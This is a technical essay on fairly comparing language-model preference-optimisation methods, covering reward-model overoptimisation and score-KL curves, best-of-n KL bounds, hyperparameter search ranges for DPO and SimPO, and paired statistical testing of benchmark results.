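A score–KL curve usually rises and then falls, as A's does in the invented example. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

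With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, they found that the gold score under PPO closely follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so their curves peaked later and higher.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in PPO. At a given distance from the reference model, the gold score was the same whatever the coefficient. A larger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, so its effect resembled stopping the run early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at the same distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they tested it with only one policy size and one reward-model size.

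If the finding holds more widely, β and training length are two ways of moving along the same curve, and comparing two methods at a single β and training step means comparing arbitrary points on their two curves. Tang and colleagues' experiments with preference losses also suggest this. When they pooled checkpoints from every β and every stage of training, the points from neighbouring values of β formed a nearly continuous curve. Runs with a lower β reached a given distance earlier. The choice of β still mattered in practice, because with DPO's loss a β of 0.01 quickly took the policy past its peak performance, while a β of 100 kept it too close to its starting point to reach a peak.

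In the same experiments, much of the difference between losses disappeared once β was swept. The best β for the squared loss was about a tenth of the best β for most other losses, but across the sweep all the losses had similar curves, with peaks of similar height at a similar KL divergence. To estimate each loss's best performance at a given β, Tang and colleagues used the 90th percentile of its checkpoint scores instead of the maximum, so that a single lucky checkpoint would matter less. The exponential loss looked slightly better than the rest, but they doubt that the difference is statistically significant.

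Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) reached a partly different result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which has a hinge loss, to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew, although none of them uses a separate reward model that the policy could exploit. Runs with a weak KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of the first epoch. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

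DPO and SLiC performed alike, but IPO seemed less prone to over-optimisation, and the largest IPO model showed little or none. IPO also reached lower KL divergences at the same β, so part of its apparent robustness may come from covering a smaller range of KL divergences. A curve that stops before the usual peak can't show a decline after it. Running IPO with smaller values of β, to take it as far from the reference model as DPO went, could show how much of the difference comes from the smaller range.

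### How far is worth going

The useful range of distances depends on the preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement in true reward, assuming that the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. Measured in standard deviations of the reward, the gain is at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\min\{\mathrm{KL},\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

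where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the preference data and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt.

The first limit exists because a policy moves further from the reference model as it becomes more selective. A policy that keeps only the best 1 in 150 of the reference model's responses moves about 5 nats away. With normal rewards, those responses are on average 2.8 standard deviations better than a typical one, a little under the limit of 3.2. The second limit exists because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses. The data contain no information about the rest, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of the covered responses that suit the prompt.

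Once the two limits are equal, moving further from the reference model can't raise the maximum gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. If every response suited every prompt ($p = 1$), 600 comparisons would support about 7.1 nats and 300,000 about 13.3. That is 500 times as much data, but it would raise the maximum gain by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest gold score depends on $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a fit to $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. This test can't distinguish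 between the two logarithmic forms, although the square root fit better for the larger proxies.

They used the same 128 prompts to choose the number of responses that gave the peak and to report that peak. The bias is probably small, since neighbouring numbers lead to mostly the same choices. A larger limitation is that they picked or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training policies. If the result carries over to training, two methods are comparable at equal KL divergence only when they learned from the same amount of preference data, and a comparison at 15 nats may be past the useful range for both.

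### A recent comparison: KLQ and PPO

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, drew reward–KL curves to compare PPO with their own method, KLQ, which has the same objective. KLQ predicts the value of each possible next token and expresses these predictions through the policy's probabilities, so improving the predictions also changes the policy. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on summarisation and dialogue at a range of KL coefficients, then measured reward and KL divergence on held-out prompts at the end of training.

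KLQ and PPO had very similar curves. Both curves fluctuated, and Brown and colleagues attribute most of the differences between them to noise. They took their default settings from an implementation that others had already optimised for PPO, so KLQ might improve with its own tuning.

They then asked GPT-4o mini to choose between the two methods' answers, and it chose KLQ's more often at every coefficient on both tasks. This test used only 32 prompts per dataset, and the researchers report 80% intervals. At a true win rate of 50%, the standard error on 32 independent prompts is 8.8 percentage points, so an 80% interval extends about 11 points either way and a 95% interval about 17.

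The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, which gives 64 verdicts and cancels any preference for the first answer. But two verdicts on the same pair aren't independent, so the 64 verdicts give only as much information as 32 to 64 independent ones. Depending on where in that range the number falls, KLQ would need to win at least 62% to 67% of the time at a single coefficient to rule out a tie at the 95% level. A true win rate of 55% would be a useful improvement, and detecting it would take about 400 prompts.

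KLQ's wins at every coefficient are stronger evidence than any one of these intervals, but they aren't independent. Each task uses the same 32 prompts for every coefficient, so if those prompts happen to favor KLQ, all its win rates on that task rise together. The judge also compared the policies at equal coefficients, where they may have moved different distances from the reference model. The sample can rule out a large advantage for PPO, but it can't establish a small one for KLQ.

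### Best-of-n as a comparison point

Best-of-$n$ sampling improves answers without training. The reference model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Raising $n$ moves the resulting distribution further from the reference model, so best-of-$n$ has its own score–KL curve. A new training method should be compared with that curve.

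Researchers usually calculate its KL divergence with a formula. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. For an ordinary response, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The average of $u$ is $n/(n+1)$, which is also the win rate against the reference model if the same reward model is the judge. With four responses, best-of-$n$ wins 80% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.64 nats.

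But this derivation assumes that no response comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, the model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-$n$ returns the worse one only if all $n$ samples are that response, which has probability $2^{-n}$. Even a policy that always gave the better response would have a KL divergence of only $\log 2$, so best-of-$n$ can't exceed $\log 2$ for any $n$.

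| $n$ | Formula | True KL divergence, two responses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.46 nats |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 0.69 nats |

The formula is accurate when $n$ is small compared with the number of plausible responses, as with long, open-ended answers. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it loose even when $n$ was about 20. They propose an estimator that uses the reference model's probability for the chosen response, and it stayed close to the true value in their tests.

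Because the formula can only overstate the distance, published best-of-$n$ curves may lie too far to the right. A trained method that ties with best-of-$n$ on such a plot may therefore perform worse than it at the same distance.

Best-of-$n$ is hard to beat at a given KL divergence from the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence to reach the same gold score. With no KL penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while best-of-$n$'s grows only with the logarithm of $n$. When they compared the two at equal proxy scores, the methods looked much more alike, and PPO eventually reached the higher gold score. Best-of-$n$ also requires generating $n$ responses for every answer a user sees, and a score–KL plot doesn't show that extra computation.

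### Objections to matching KL divergence

Gao and colleagues conclude from this result that researchers shouldn't use KL divergence to compare how much optimisation two methods have done. A policy can move many nats in ways that have no effect on the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot. Their point is correct, but it doesn't rule out score–KL curves. A curve can show how far a method had to move the policy to reach a score without treating that distance as a measure of optimisation. If some of the movement has no effect on the reward, the method's curve should be lower.

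Two policies at the same distance from the reference model may have changed in different ways. Length is the clearest example. Divergence adds up over tokens, so a policy that differs from the reference model by 0.02 nats per token is 4 nats away if its answers have 200 tokens and 8 nats away if they have 400. The 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length alone predicted its log-ratio better for smaller models and for the policies that training had held closest to the reference model. Two methods matched at a small distance may therefore differ mainly in how much of that distance comes from longer answers. In the same study, adding a length correction to the training loss changed the curve of quality against distance but didn't prevent over-optimisation. Researchers should report average length beside each point and use a length-controlled score, though this leaves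 other differences, such as tone or refusals, unmeasured.

Noise in the KL estimate also matters, especially where the curve is steep. If the log-ratio varies between responses with a standard deviation of 8 nats, an estimate from 300 responses has a standard error of about 0.5 nats. Method A in the invented example gains about 1.2 pp per nat between 4 and 10 nats, so this error shifts the comparison by around 0.5 pp. That is small next to B's lead of 3 pp but would matter for a lead of 1 pp. The error hardly matters near the peak, where the curve is flat. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces this error but not the variation between training runs, which is probably what made the KLQ and PPO curves wobble.

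To show that one method's best model is better than another's, the relevant numbers are the peaks of the two curves, with each peak chosen on a selection set, because nobody deploys a model for being 10 nats from its starting point. Suppose A had reached 38% at 40 nats instead of falling to 28%. A user interested only in this benchmark should then choose A, even though B leads at every shared distance.

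Distance still matters to a user who wants to keep the abilities the reference model already had. Beirami and colleagues give this as the reason for preferring a small KL divergence. However, KL divergence measures those abilities only indirectly. Where tests of them exist, researchers can plot test results on the horizontal axis instead.

### The same method with other control variables

Interpretability researchers face a similar choice when they compare sparse autoencoders. These networks reconstruct a language model's internal activity from a few features in a large dictionary, in the hope that people can understand each feature. Using more features at a time makes the reconstruction more accurate but harder to interpret. Some designs penalise active features with a coefficient, but others keep a fixed number of the strongest features, so there is no coefficient to share. Two designs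 that both use a coefficient may still have different numbers of active features at the same value. The fair comparison is to train each design at several settings and plot reconstruction error against the average number of active features. Equal sparsity doesn't guarantee equally understandable features, just as equal KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar changes in behaviour.

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, while leaving its other abilities intact. A method can score perfectly on forgetting by ruining the model. If one method lowers accuracy on the unwanted topic to 30% and another only to 40%, but the first lowers the score on a general knowledge test by 10 points and the second by 1, these results don't show which method is better. Researchers would need to run both at several strengths and compare how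 much each forgets at the same loss of general ability, say 2 points. Users care about general ability directly, so matching it needs less justification than matching KL divergence. The result still depends on which abilities the general test covers.

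## Which hyperparameters to share and which to tune for each method

To draw a score–KL curve, researchers vary β and keep a method's other settings fixed. They still have to choose those settings and decide which ones both methods should share. A setting is safe to share if it means the same thing for both methods. Preference pairs are the same data whichever loss uses them, but a learning rate that suits one loss may ruin a model trained with another.

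### Three groups of settings

| Settings | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, starting model | Share | Either can change the score by more than the loss does |
| Test prompts, decoding, judge | Share | They make up the measurement |
| Learning rate, β, method-specific terms | Tune for each method | The best value depends on the loss |
| Epochs, batch size, compute | Decide by the claim | A limit on them may be part of the question |

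Training data can easily hide the effect of a loss. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3.1-8B answer each prompt several times and built preference pairs from the answers in two ways. In the first, a reward model scored the answers, and in the second, a language model compared them with each other. The second raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 15% for DPO and 20% for SimPO. A team that trains its new loss on new data and its baseline on old data can't tell whether the loss or the data produced the gain.

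Papers that use the same benchmark can differ in decoding as well as in opponent and judge. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sampled AlpacaEval 2 answers at a temperature of 0.7, whereas *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) took the most probable token at each step.

The learning rate is one of the hyperparameters to tune for each method, because losses differ in which pairs they emphasise and in how soon the gradient on a pair fades. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying a loss by ten barely changes training, but this rescaling doesn't remove those differences. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the best learning rate Pan and colleagues found was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for SimPO.

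Two methods can need different values of β even when they use the same loss. Pan and colleagues first train a model with DPO or SimPO, then use the result as the reference model in a second DPO run, which starts again from the original model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the best β was 0.005 for ordinary DPO and 0.2 for their method, 40 times as large. A likely reason is the weight that DPO's gradient gives to each pair:

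$$\lambda = \sigma(\beta G)$$

Here $G$ is the log-probability margin of the preferred response over the rejected one under the reference model, minus the same margin under the policy. In ordinary DPO, the two models are identical at the first step, so $G$ is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. With a trained reference model, $G$ might be 10 nats on a pair that this model learned well. The weight is then 0.73 at β = 0.1 but only 0.51 at β = 0.005, so with a very small β, the trained reference model would hardly change the pairs' relative weights early in training.

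How many epochs and how much compute each method should get depends on the paper's claim. Because the Pre-DPO recipe trains two models in succession, Pan and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO for two epochs, which takes the same amount of compute. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 36.3% after one epoch of DPO, 35.2% after two, and 39.3% with Pre-DPO. This supports the claim that Pre-DPO is better than DPO when both use the same training compute. To claim that it is better than DPO at its best, they would also need a separate hyperparameter search for two-epoch DPO, because a longer run may need a lower learning rate.

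Batch size often matters less. While building the Apertus 1.5 models, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*) ran DPO with 60 combinations of learning rate, β and batch size, and the ten best included all three batch sizes (128, 256 and 512). So two methods can probably share a batch size if researchers tune the learning rate at that size. Changing the batch size later would also change the number of updates, since an epoch of 60,000 pairs takes 469 updates at a batch size of 128 and 118 at 512.

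### What a poor setting costs

Mahadik and colleagues measured how strongly DPO's results depend on the learning rate and β. They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the same example answers. They then trained each with DPO for one epoch on Dolci, a dataset of about 259,000 preference pairs. At every model size, they tried all nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), then added more settings where results looked promising, for a total of 70 runs. They scored the trained models on eleven benchmarks, four of which are chat benchmarks that use a judge.

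At 4 billion parameters, the best setting scored about 295 Elo points above the worst. Elo is a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so the best model should win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on its starting model by 176 points, equivalent to winning 73.3% of comparisons with it. The worst settings left the model below its starting point, so a poor choice could more than cancel DPO's gain.

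A new method that wins 53% of direct comparisons with a baseline leads it by about 21 Elo points. The 295-point range across settings is 14 times as large, though its size partly reflects how extreme the settings were. A competent team would avoid the worst settings, but even a fairly small tuning error could account for a 21-point lead.

Validation loss was a poor guide for choosing settings. Mahadik and colleagues measured each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the best setting tried and 1 for the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss on 1,300 held-out pairs gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the others. At 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

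β appears inside DPO's loss, so two models with the same preferences can have different losses if their β differs. Mahadik and colleagues tried to remove this effect by comparing learning rates only within each value of β, but the rank correlation between low loss and high benchmark scores still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across the five model sizes. Preference accuracy, the share of pairs on which the preferred response has gained more probability than the rejected one, doesn't depend on the scale of β. Its ranking of the settings almost perfectly matched the ranking by benchmark score for the two smallest models, but the correlations for the other three were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11.

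The best learning rate also depended on what the benchmarks measured. At 8 billion parameters, it was ten times lower for chat (4 × 10⁻⁷) than for the other benchmarks (4 × 10⁻⁶). If researchers tune two methods on chat and then report mathematics, they measure the side effects of chat tuning, which may be larger for one method than for the other. Rankings of the settings were mostly similar across the chat benchmarks, with average rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.84. For the other benchmarks, the averages ranged from −0.10 to 0.27, so none of them can stand in for the rest.

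Each setting had only one training seed, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be luck. The correlations are also rough, because with nine settings and no true relationship, a rank correlation would typically be about 0.35 above or below zero. The same pattern across several model sizes is stronger evidence than any one correlation or winning setting.

### Carrying settings over

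Researchers often take settings from an earlier paper or a smaller model because a new search takes a lot of compute. Mahadik and colleagues tested how well settings carry over between model sizes, using the nine settings that all their models shared. The best setting at 1.7 billion parameters was almost the worst at 4 billion, with a regret of 0.997. But the best setting at 0.6 billion had a regret of only 0.29 at 8 billion, so a smaller difference in size didn't make a setting safer to reuse.

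They also repeated the nine settings on a second preference dataset, UltraFeedback, starting from the same models.

| Model size | Regret of Dolci's best setting on UltraFeedback | Regret of UltraFeedback's best setting on Dolci |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8 and 14 billion parameters, whichever of the nine settings was best on one dataset was worst on the other. Regret measures only where a setting falls between the best and worst, so a value of 1.00 doesn't show how many points the model lost.

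The length of the runs may explain part of this reversal. UltraFeedback has fewer pairs, so one epoch took about 469 updates, compared with 2,031 on Dolci. For the two largest models, the best learning rate was four times higher on UltraFeedback, which nearly offsets having about a quarter as many updates. The reversal might therefore depend more on the number of pairs than on their content. Training on 60,000 Dolci pairs would help separate the two explanations. In either case, a team that copies a learning rate from a paper with a much larger dataset may undertrain its baseline.

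Xu and colleagues had mixed results when they reused settings. They chose a learning rate and β for DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.0 and applied them to the same-sized version 1.5. As a check, they tried a learning rate five times higher on an intermediate version, and the average scores changed by at most 0.1 points.

Reusing hyperparameters on a larger model was less successful. For online DPO, which trains on the model's own fresh answers, the best setting at 8 billion parameters was a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ with β at 0.1. On a 70-billion-parameter model, this setting shortened the average answer from 280 to 160 tokens and lowered the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate with β at 0.25 avoided these problems. The average over all benchmarks rose from 46.3 before training to 47.6 with the old setting and 49.1 with the new one, so tuning for the larger model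 roughly doubled the measured gain from online DPO.

### Inherited search ranges

Teams that tune their baseline often take the values to try from earlier papers. Pan and colleagues chose theirs with reference to Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper, but added four values of β to the three it used for DPO (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also started from values common in earlier papers.

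The best β for DPO has often been at the edge of the range, so a better value may lie outside it:

| Study | Models and data | Range of β | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahadik and colleagues | Qwen3, all five sizes, Dolci | 0.01–0.04 (0.08 at 4B) | 0.01, lower edge |
| Mahadik and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B to 14B, UltraFeedback | 0.01–0.04 | 0.04, upper edge |
| Pan and colleagues | Two base models | 0.005–1.0 | 0.005, lower edge |
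| Pan and colleagues | Two instruction-tuned models | 0.005–1.0 | 0.05 and 0.01 |
| Xu and colleagues | Apertus 1.0 8B | 0.01–1.0 | 0.05 |

*For Mahadik and colleagues, the best β is the one with the highest average over all eleven benchmarks.*

Meng and colleagues' three β values would have been adequate for Apertus and the two instruction-tuned models. For the two base models, they would have missed the best value found so far, and even the wider search may have stopped too soon. The Dolci results don't show how much a β below 0.01 would have helped. So a baseline tuned over a range taken from earlier work may be weaker than it looks, by an unknown amount.

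New methods can also be tuned over too narrow a range. Pan and colleagues tried only two values of β for SimPO, 2.0 and 2.5, and the higher one was best for all four of their models, so a value above 2.5 might have worked better. Meng and colleagues had tried the same two values.

If the best value is at the edge of the search range, the remedy is to extend the range until there are worse values on both sides. Xu and colleagues did this for length-normalised DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. The best β in their first search was 25, the highest value they had tried. They then tried 50 and 100, which did worse, so they kept 25.

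Their results also show how the choice of range can reverse a conclusion. They trained with standard and length-normalised DPO from the same model and averaged the scores on 16 benchmarks. The best standard run averaged 51.9. The best length-normalised run depends on which values of β a reader includes:

| Values of β for length-normalised DPO | Best average | Lead over standard DPO |
|---|---|---|
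| 0.5 and 2.5 | 51.1 | −0.8 |
| 0.5, 2.5 and 5 | 51.9 | 0.0 |
| 0.5, 2.5, 5 and 25 | 53.4 | +1.5 |

Standard DPO comes out ahead with the narrowest search range but clearly behind with the widest. Ahrabian and colleagues searched the same β from 1.0 to 3.5. That range may have suited their model, but a team that copied it for Apertus would probably have chosen standard DPO and rejected the better method.

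Choosing β at a fixed learning rate and then tuning the learning rate saves runs, but it can miss the best setting. In the Apertus runs, a larger β allowed a higher learning rate. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the best β for length-normalised DPO was 5, and raising the learning rate at that β only lowered the score. A team that searched this way from 10⁻⁷ would have stopped at 51.9 and reported a tie with standard DPO. The best setting, with β at 25 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, scored 1.5 points higher.

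Pan and colleagues also search in two stages, but they carry the two best settings into the second stage. In the Apertus example, β = 25 came second at the low learning rate, so their rule would have kept it and led to the best setting. Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching both hyperparameters together, which is safer still.

### Comparisons that tuned every method

Ahrabian and colleagues object to the common practice of comparing the best version of a new method, found through a search, with a baseline at default settings. They instead compared methods across whole grids of settings. They trained Phi-3 Medium on preference data about safety and helpfulness, then used a reward model to evaluate its responses to prompts from a different dataset. For each method, they varied the number of epochs, the learning rate and the method's own hyperparameters, using about 86,000 GPU-hours in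 total.

At their best settings, the three methods performed similarly:

| | DPO | Length-normalised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the starting model | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| Average response length (tokens) | 119.8 | 100.8 | 92.4 |

*Calculated from the relative differences that Ahrabian and colleagues report.*

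In direct comparisons between the best models, SimPO beat DPO on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. The researchers then compared models at the 75th percentile of each grid, meaning models that did better than three quarters of the runs with the same method, and DPO's win rate fell to 44.3%. They conclude that DPO is harder to tune and that comparing only the best models hides this.

Their grids differed in two ways that affect this conclusion. For each learning rate and number of epochs, SimPO had 24 combinations of its own hyperparameters and DPO had five. The researchers picked the starting model by its score on the test prompts, and if they picked each method's best run the same way, SimPO had almost five times as many chances of a lucky score. The percentile comparison largely avoids that problem but depends on the width of the grid. DPO's β varied by a factor of 50, from 0.01 to 0.5,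 while SimPO's varied only from 1.0 to 2.5. A wider range includes more poor settings, so DPO may look fragile partly because it was tested more harshly. The researchers extended their ranges until scores levelled off or became erratic, but that doesn't make the ranges equally demanding.

Other tuned comparisons disagree on whether SimPO beats DPO. Meng and colleagues had found SimPO 5.3 pp ahead on the Mistral model described earlier. Pan and colleagues found both outcomes:

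| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 10.5% | 13.1% | +2.6 pp |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 24.8% | 34.7% | +9.9 pp |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3% | 33.8% | −2.5 pp |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.2% | 51.7% | −0.5 pp |

*Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers first fine-tuned both base models on example answers.*

Pan and colleagues suggest that the preference data explain the pattern. The preferred and rejected responses differed more in length in the data for the base models, which would make SimPO's length normalisation more useful. Incomplete tuning could also explain the pattern, because SimPO led on exactly the two models for which DPO's best β was at the lower edge of its search range. Running DPO with β at 0.002 and 0.001 would show whether a wider search closes the gap. The gap on Qwen is almost 10 points, so the preference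 data probably explain at least part of it.

The Apertus results also depend on which score researchers tune for. Length-normalised DPO beat standard DPO by 1.5 points on the average of 16 benchmarks, but its best-average model scored 30.2 on AlpacaEval, against 37.7 for standard DPO's best-average model. The highest AlpacaEval scores among the ten best runs of each method were 44.1 and 44.4, so a paper about chat quality could have reported a tie.

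These comparisons suggest that a lead of a few points on one model and dataset can disappear on another, even when researchers have tuned both methods' hyperparameters. They don't establish a single ranking of the methods.

### Equal tuning budgets

If every method gets the same number of trials, the trials for a method with more hyperparameters have to cover a larger space. Suppose a quarter of each hyperparameter's range works well, and a run succeeds only if every value falls in that quarter. With 16 random trials, the chance of at least one success is 64% for a method with two hyperparameters and 22% for a method with three.

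Someone who can run only 16 trials does face this handicap, so a comparison for that setting should reflect it, but it is irrelevant to a claim about how well the methods perform at their best.

Researchers can cover both cases by plotting the expected best score against the number of trials. Suppose that they have finished $N$ runs of one method and sorted the scores from lowest, $v_1$, to highest, $v_N$. If someone draws $n$ of these runs at random, allowing repeats, the expected best score is

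$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

The first power is the probability that all $n$ draws come from the $i$ lowest runs. Subtracting the second leaves the probability that run $i$ is the best one drawn.

The first Apertus search for length-normalised DPO had 16 runs. Six didn't improve on the starting model, which averaged 47.8. A team could have kept the starting model instead, so the calculation counts each of those six runs as 47.8.

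| Random trials | Expected best average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49.4 |
| 2 | 50.5 |
| 4 | 51.7 |
| 8 | 52.6 |
| 16 | 53.1 |

With four trials, length-normalised DPO would on average score slightly below the 51.9 that standard DPO reached after 60 runs. With eight, it would score higher. Readers therefore need to know the number of trials as well as the best score. These averages still depend on the search range, and they also contain selection bias if researchers use the reported benchmark to choose the best run.

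A method with a lower best score can still be easier to tune. At least ten of the 60 standard runs were within 0.5 points of the best, so four random trials would include one of them about 52% of the time. Only two of the 16 length-normalised runs were that close to their own best, so four trials would have a 41% chance of including one.

Setting the tuning budget in compute instead of trials accounts for runs that need different amounts of compute. The budget should include any model that a method needs before its main training. The recipe in *Pre-DPO* first needs a tuned DPO or SimPO model, so its budget has to cover two searches. The budget should also include evaluation, which took 29% of the 11,849 GPU-hours that Mahadik and colleagues report for training and evaluation together.

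Short runs can reduce the compute needed for a search. After about 30% of training, the rank correlation between the settings' current and final average scores was between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. A team with enough compute for four full runs could train eight settings for 30% of the schedule and finish only the best two, using the compute of 3.8 full runs. But the early rankings sometimes fluctuated. For one model on UltraFeedback, the correlation on the chat benchmarks was 0.08 after a fifth of training and 0.72 after about 30%. Stopping poor runs early can also eliminate a method's best setting if that method learns slowly, so researchers should use a few full runs to check that early scores predict final scores for both methods.

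The choice of search algorithm seems to matter less than the search range. Mahadik and colleagues simulated five search algorithms by interpolating between their finished runs. With compute for about two full runs, they could not detect a difference between the algorithms. With compute for about 16, the most consistent algorithm scored 0.08 to 0.16 higher than random search, on a standardised scale where random search scored about 1. Random search is therefore a reasonable choice for a comparison, and it makes it easy to give both methods the same number of trials.

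### When untuned defaults are fair

Leaving every method at its default settings shows how well the methods will perform for users who can't run a hyperparameter search. It also takes less compute, so a study can cover more models and datasets. A result that holds on ten models without tuning may be more useful than one that holds on a single model after 60 runs per method.

If the new method's defaults come from a search in the same paper, while the baseline's defaults come from a paper about other models and data, the comparison is between a tuned method and an untuned one. The Dolci and UltraFeedback runs show how badly settings chosen for other data can work for a baseline.

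To compare default settings fairly, researchers should fix both methods' settings on one group of models and datasets, then compare the methods on others. If the baseline's inventors explained how its defaults should change with model size and the number of updates, researchers should state this too, because following that advice is part of using the method as intended. If the new method wins, a small search around the baseline's defaults, with perhaps three learning rates and three values of β, shows whether a user could have matched the new method with nine runs of the baseline.

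## Testing the difference against noise and a correctly run baseline

Suppose researchers have tuned both methods and chosen every checkpoint on separate prompts, and the new method wins 33% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 while the baseline wins 30%. The gap would change if they repeated the experiment, so they need to know how much it would vary. They also need to know whether they ran the baseline correctly, because repeating the experiment would repeat any mistake in the baseline.

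### Sources of variation

| Source | What changes between repetitions | What reduces the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Order of the examples and other random choices in training | More training runs |
| Sampled responses | A model's answer to the same prompt | Several responses per prompt |
| Prompts | Which prompts the benchmark happens to contain | More prompts, paired comparison |
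| Judge | The verdict on the same answers | Repeated verdicts, several judges |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning a benchmark measures only prediction noise. Suppose two models each repeat their own answers exactly on every run, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other gets 52. Rerunning the same questions would never change their scores, but on a fresh set of 100 questions each score would typically move by about 5, so the lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better.

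Published error bars often leave out some of this variation. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. A lead reported as two standard errors would then be only about one correctly calculated standard error.

A common mistake is to treat related questions as independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for a reading test with many questions about each passage. The correct standard error, which groups questions by passage, was three times the one that treated every question as independent. Researchers make the same mistake if they sample five responses to each of 805 prompts and treat the 4,025 responses as independent.

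### Paired comparison

The obvious way to compare two models is to put an error bar on each score and combine the two. But both models answered the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If researchers subtract the two scores prompt by prompt, this shared difficulty cancels. The standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

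where $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' per-prompt scores. Separate error bars amount to assuming that $\rho$ is zero.

In the invented case, each method either wins or loses on each of the 805 prompts. The new method wins 266 and the baseline wins 242. Only the prompts where one method wins and the other loses are evidence about which is better.

| Prompts with different outcomes | Only the new method wins | Only the baseline wins | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
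|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 38 | 1.2 pp | 2.4 |
| 300 | 162 | 138 | 2.1 pp | 1.4 |
| Unknown (separate error bars) | – | – | 2.3 pp | 1.3 |

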